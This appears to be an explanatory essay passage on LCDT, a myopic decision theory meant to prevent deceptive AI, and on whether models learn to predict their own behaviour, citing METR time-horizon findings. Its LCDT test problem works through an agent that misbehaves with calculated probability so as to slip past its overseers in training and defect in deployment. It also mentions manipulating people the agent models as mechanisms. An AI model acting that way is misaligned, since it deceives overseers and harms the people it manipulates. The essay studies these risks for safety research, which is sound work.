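*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, 2021) describes an agent that chooses the action with the best effects but assumes that its action can't influence any agent's decisions, including its own later ones. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Shimi and Hubinger designed it to prevent deception, which works by influencing what other people decide.

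In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent with no memory can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Misbehaving in training earns 1 point and ends the run, while behaving well earns nothing and takes the agent to the next stage. Misbehaving in use earns 4 points. With one stage of each kind, the best plan is to misbehave with probability 5/8, which earns 1.56 points on average. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does in training will affect its overseer, so it considers only the stage in use and always misbehaves. It therefore earns 1 point and its developers catch it in training, which is what Shimi and Hubinger want.

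This safety limits what the agent can do. An LCDT agent sees no point in asking a person to open a door, because it assumes that the request won't change what the person does. It also misjudges plans that depend on how its present choice will affect its later ones. Suppose the student with the essay would revise with probability 0.8 if she took the weekend extension and 0.4 if she took the one-day extension. The weekend is then worth 66 marks and the single day 63. An LCDT student has to use the same forecast for both, say 0.6, so she values the weekend at 62 and the single day at 67. She takes the single day and loses three marks on average.

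An LCDT agent therefore still uses a self-model, which is a forecast of its later decisions that stays the same whatever it does now. If it forecasts that it will do nothing from now on, it will never start a project that takes several steps. It may start a long project, such as building a factory, if it forecasts that it will probably carry on and no other agent's decision stands between the first step and the result. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this and leave open how to compute the forecast.

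An LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space while expecting its later self to keep working. LCDT's protection against deception also depends on the agent's world model marking people as agents. If the model represents a person as a mechanism rather than an agent, LCDT allows the agent to manipulate them. Shimi and Hubinger considered a milder version in which influence could pass through one later decision, but this made deception possible again. They expect LCDT to be most useful for imitating other decision-makers, which doesn't involve influencing anyone.

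### Whether self-prediction arises anyway

The opposite view is that language models will learn to predict their own behaviour even if no one designs them to. An agent's words and tool calls become part of the text it has to continue, so it should do better if it can anticipate them. People also treat a model according to how they expect it to behave, so a model may need to represent those expectations to predict people well.

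Bennett claims more broadly in *No Selves, No Consciousness* that systems develop a hierarchy of selves by learning rules that generalise well. The first self separates what the system did from what it observed, a distinction the model imitating a stock trader failed to make. The second models the listener. The third "binds the future self" and so makes it rational to trust the system over long periods.

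These are reasons training might reward self-prediction, but they don't show that it must. A model can often continue its own text by knowing how such text usually goes, just as it continues other people's. The measurements also suggest that self-prediction is hard for models. A model's answers about itself predict its behaviour less well than the behaviour of other models does. CoPE improved agents by adding an explicit objective for forecasting their next actions, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning had left something useful unlearned.

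### Longer tasks and poor forecasts

The evaluation organisation METR measures competence on long tasks by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that the new results, which include much longer tasks, show some abilities still improving exponentially.

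Models have not made comparable progress in forecasting their own success, and tests published in October 2026 still found them overconfident. These results would be hard to explain if long tasks required accurate stated forecasts. But the forecasting tests mostly used different models from those with the longest horizons. A model can also carry information about its own output that its stated estimates don't reflect, as it does with the length of its answers.

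METR's tasks may also demand little self-prediction. METR assigns the task, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to take it on. When an answer is checkable, an agent can often run its code, see what fails and try again, so it has less need to predict where it will go wrong. Models did worse where they had to rely on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor self-prediction is one possible reason, but another is that neither task has a quick way to check an answer.

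Comparing models can refute the claim that self-prediction is necessary, because one model that performs well over long horizons but forecasts its own behaviour poorly would be enough. Such comparisons can't easily show whether self-prediction helps, since newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training, and the two abilities could rise together without either causing the other. To isolate the effect, researchers have to change only the self-prediction in one system. In a study that came close to this, He and colleagues replaced a robot planner's world model with a forecast of its own lower level, which nearly doubled the planner's success rate.
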